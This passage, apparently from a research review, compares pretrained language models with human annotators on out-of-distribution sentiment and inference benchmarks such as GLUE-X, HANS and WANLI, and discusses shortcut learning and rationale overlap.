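In sentiment analysis, there is good evidence for the optimistic view that larger pretrained models stay accurate under distribution shift. In *GLUE-X*, ELECTRA-large scored 94.7% on reviews from new sources, while human annotators scored 92.4% after seeing instructions and a few examples from the training dataset. The best of the models that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned scored 95.7% on the edited film reviews in a contrast set. An undefended BERT from 2019 would be a poor baseline for new work on such data, because a larger model already removes most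 of the loss that a defence could recover.

Other results suggest that the difficulty now lies in different tasks and kinds of error. Across all eight tasks in *GLUE-X*, people lost about 8% of their score on unfamiliar data and the best model lost 16%. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, people scored 59 and the best model 38, on a scale where chance is 0. Even for sentiment, Yang and colleagues found little overlap between the words that people marked as decisive and those that influenced the models most. The F1 score for this overlap was at most 21%, and RoBERTa-large, which had 93% accuracy on the shifted reviews, scored lowest at 11%. The measure depends on how one estimates a word's influence, but the models may use cues that happen to hold for all of these review sites.

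Model size and training data also affect shortcuts differently. On HANS, the best scores among the fine-tuned models were 98.9% on pairs that merely share their words, but about 71% on each of the two parts that need more grammatical analysis. Gupta and colleagues then trained T5-11B on WANLI, an inference dataset partly written by GPT-3 and designed around difficult patterns. Accuracy on familiar pairs was lower, at 78.3%, but the model no longer failed on any part of HANS.
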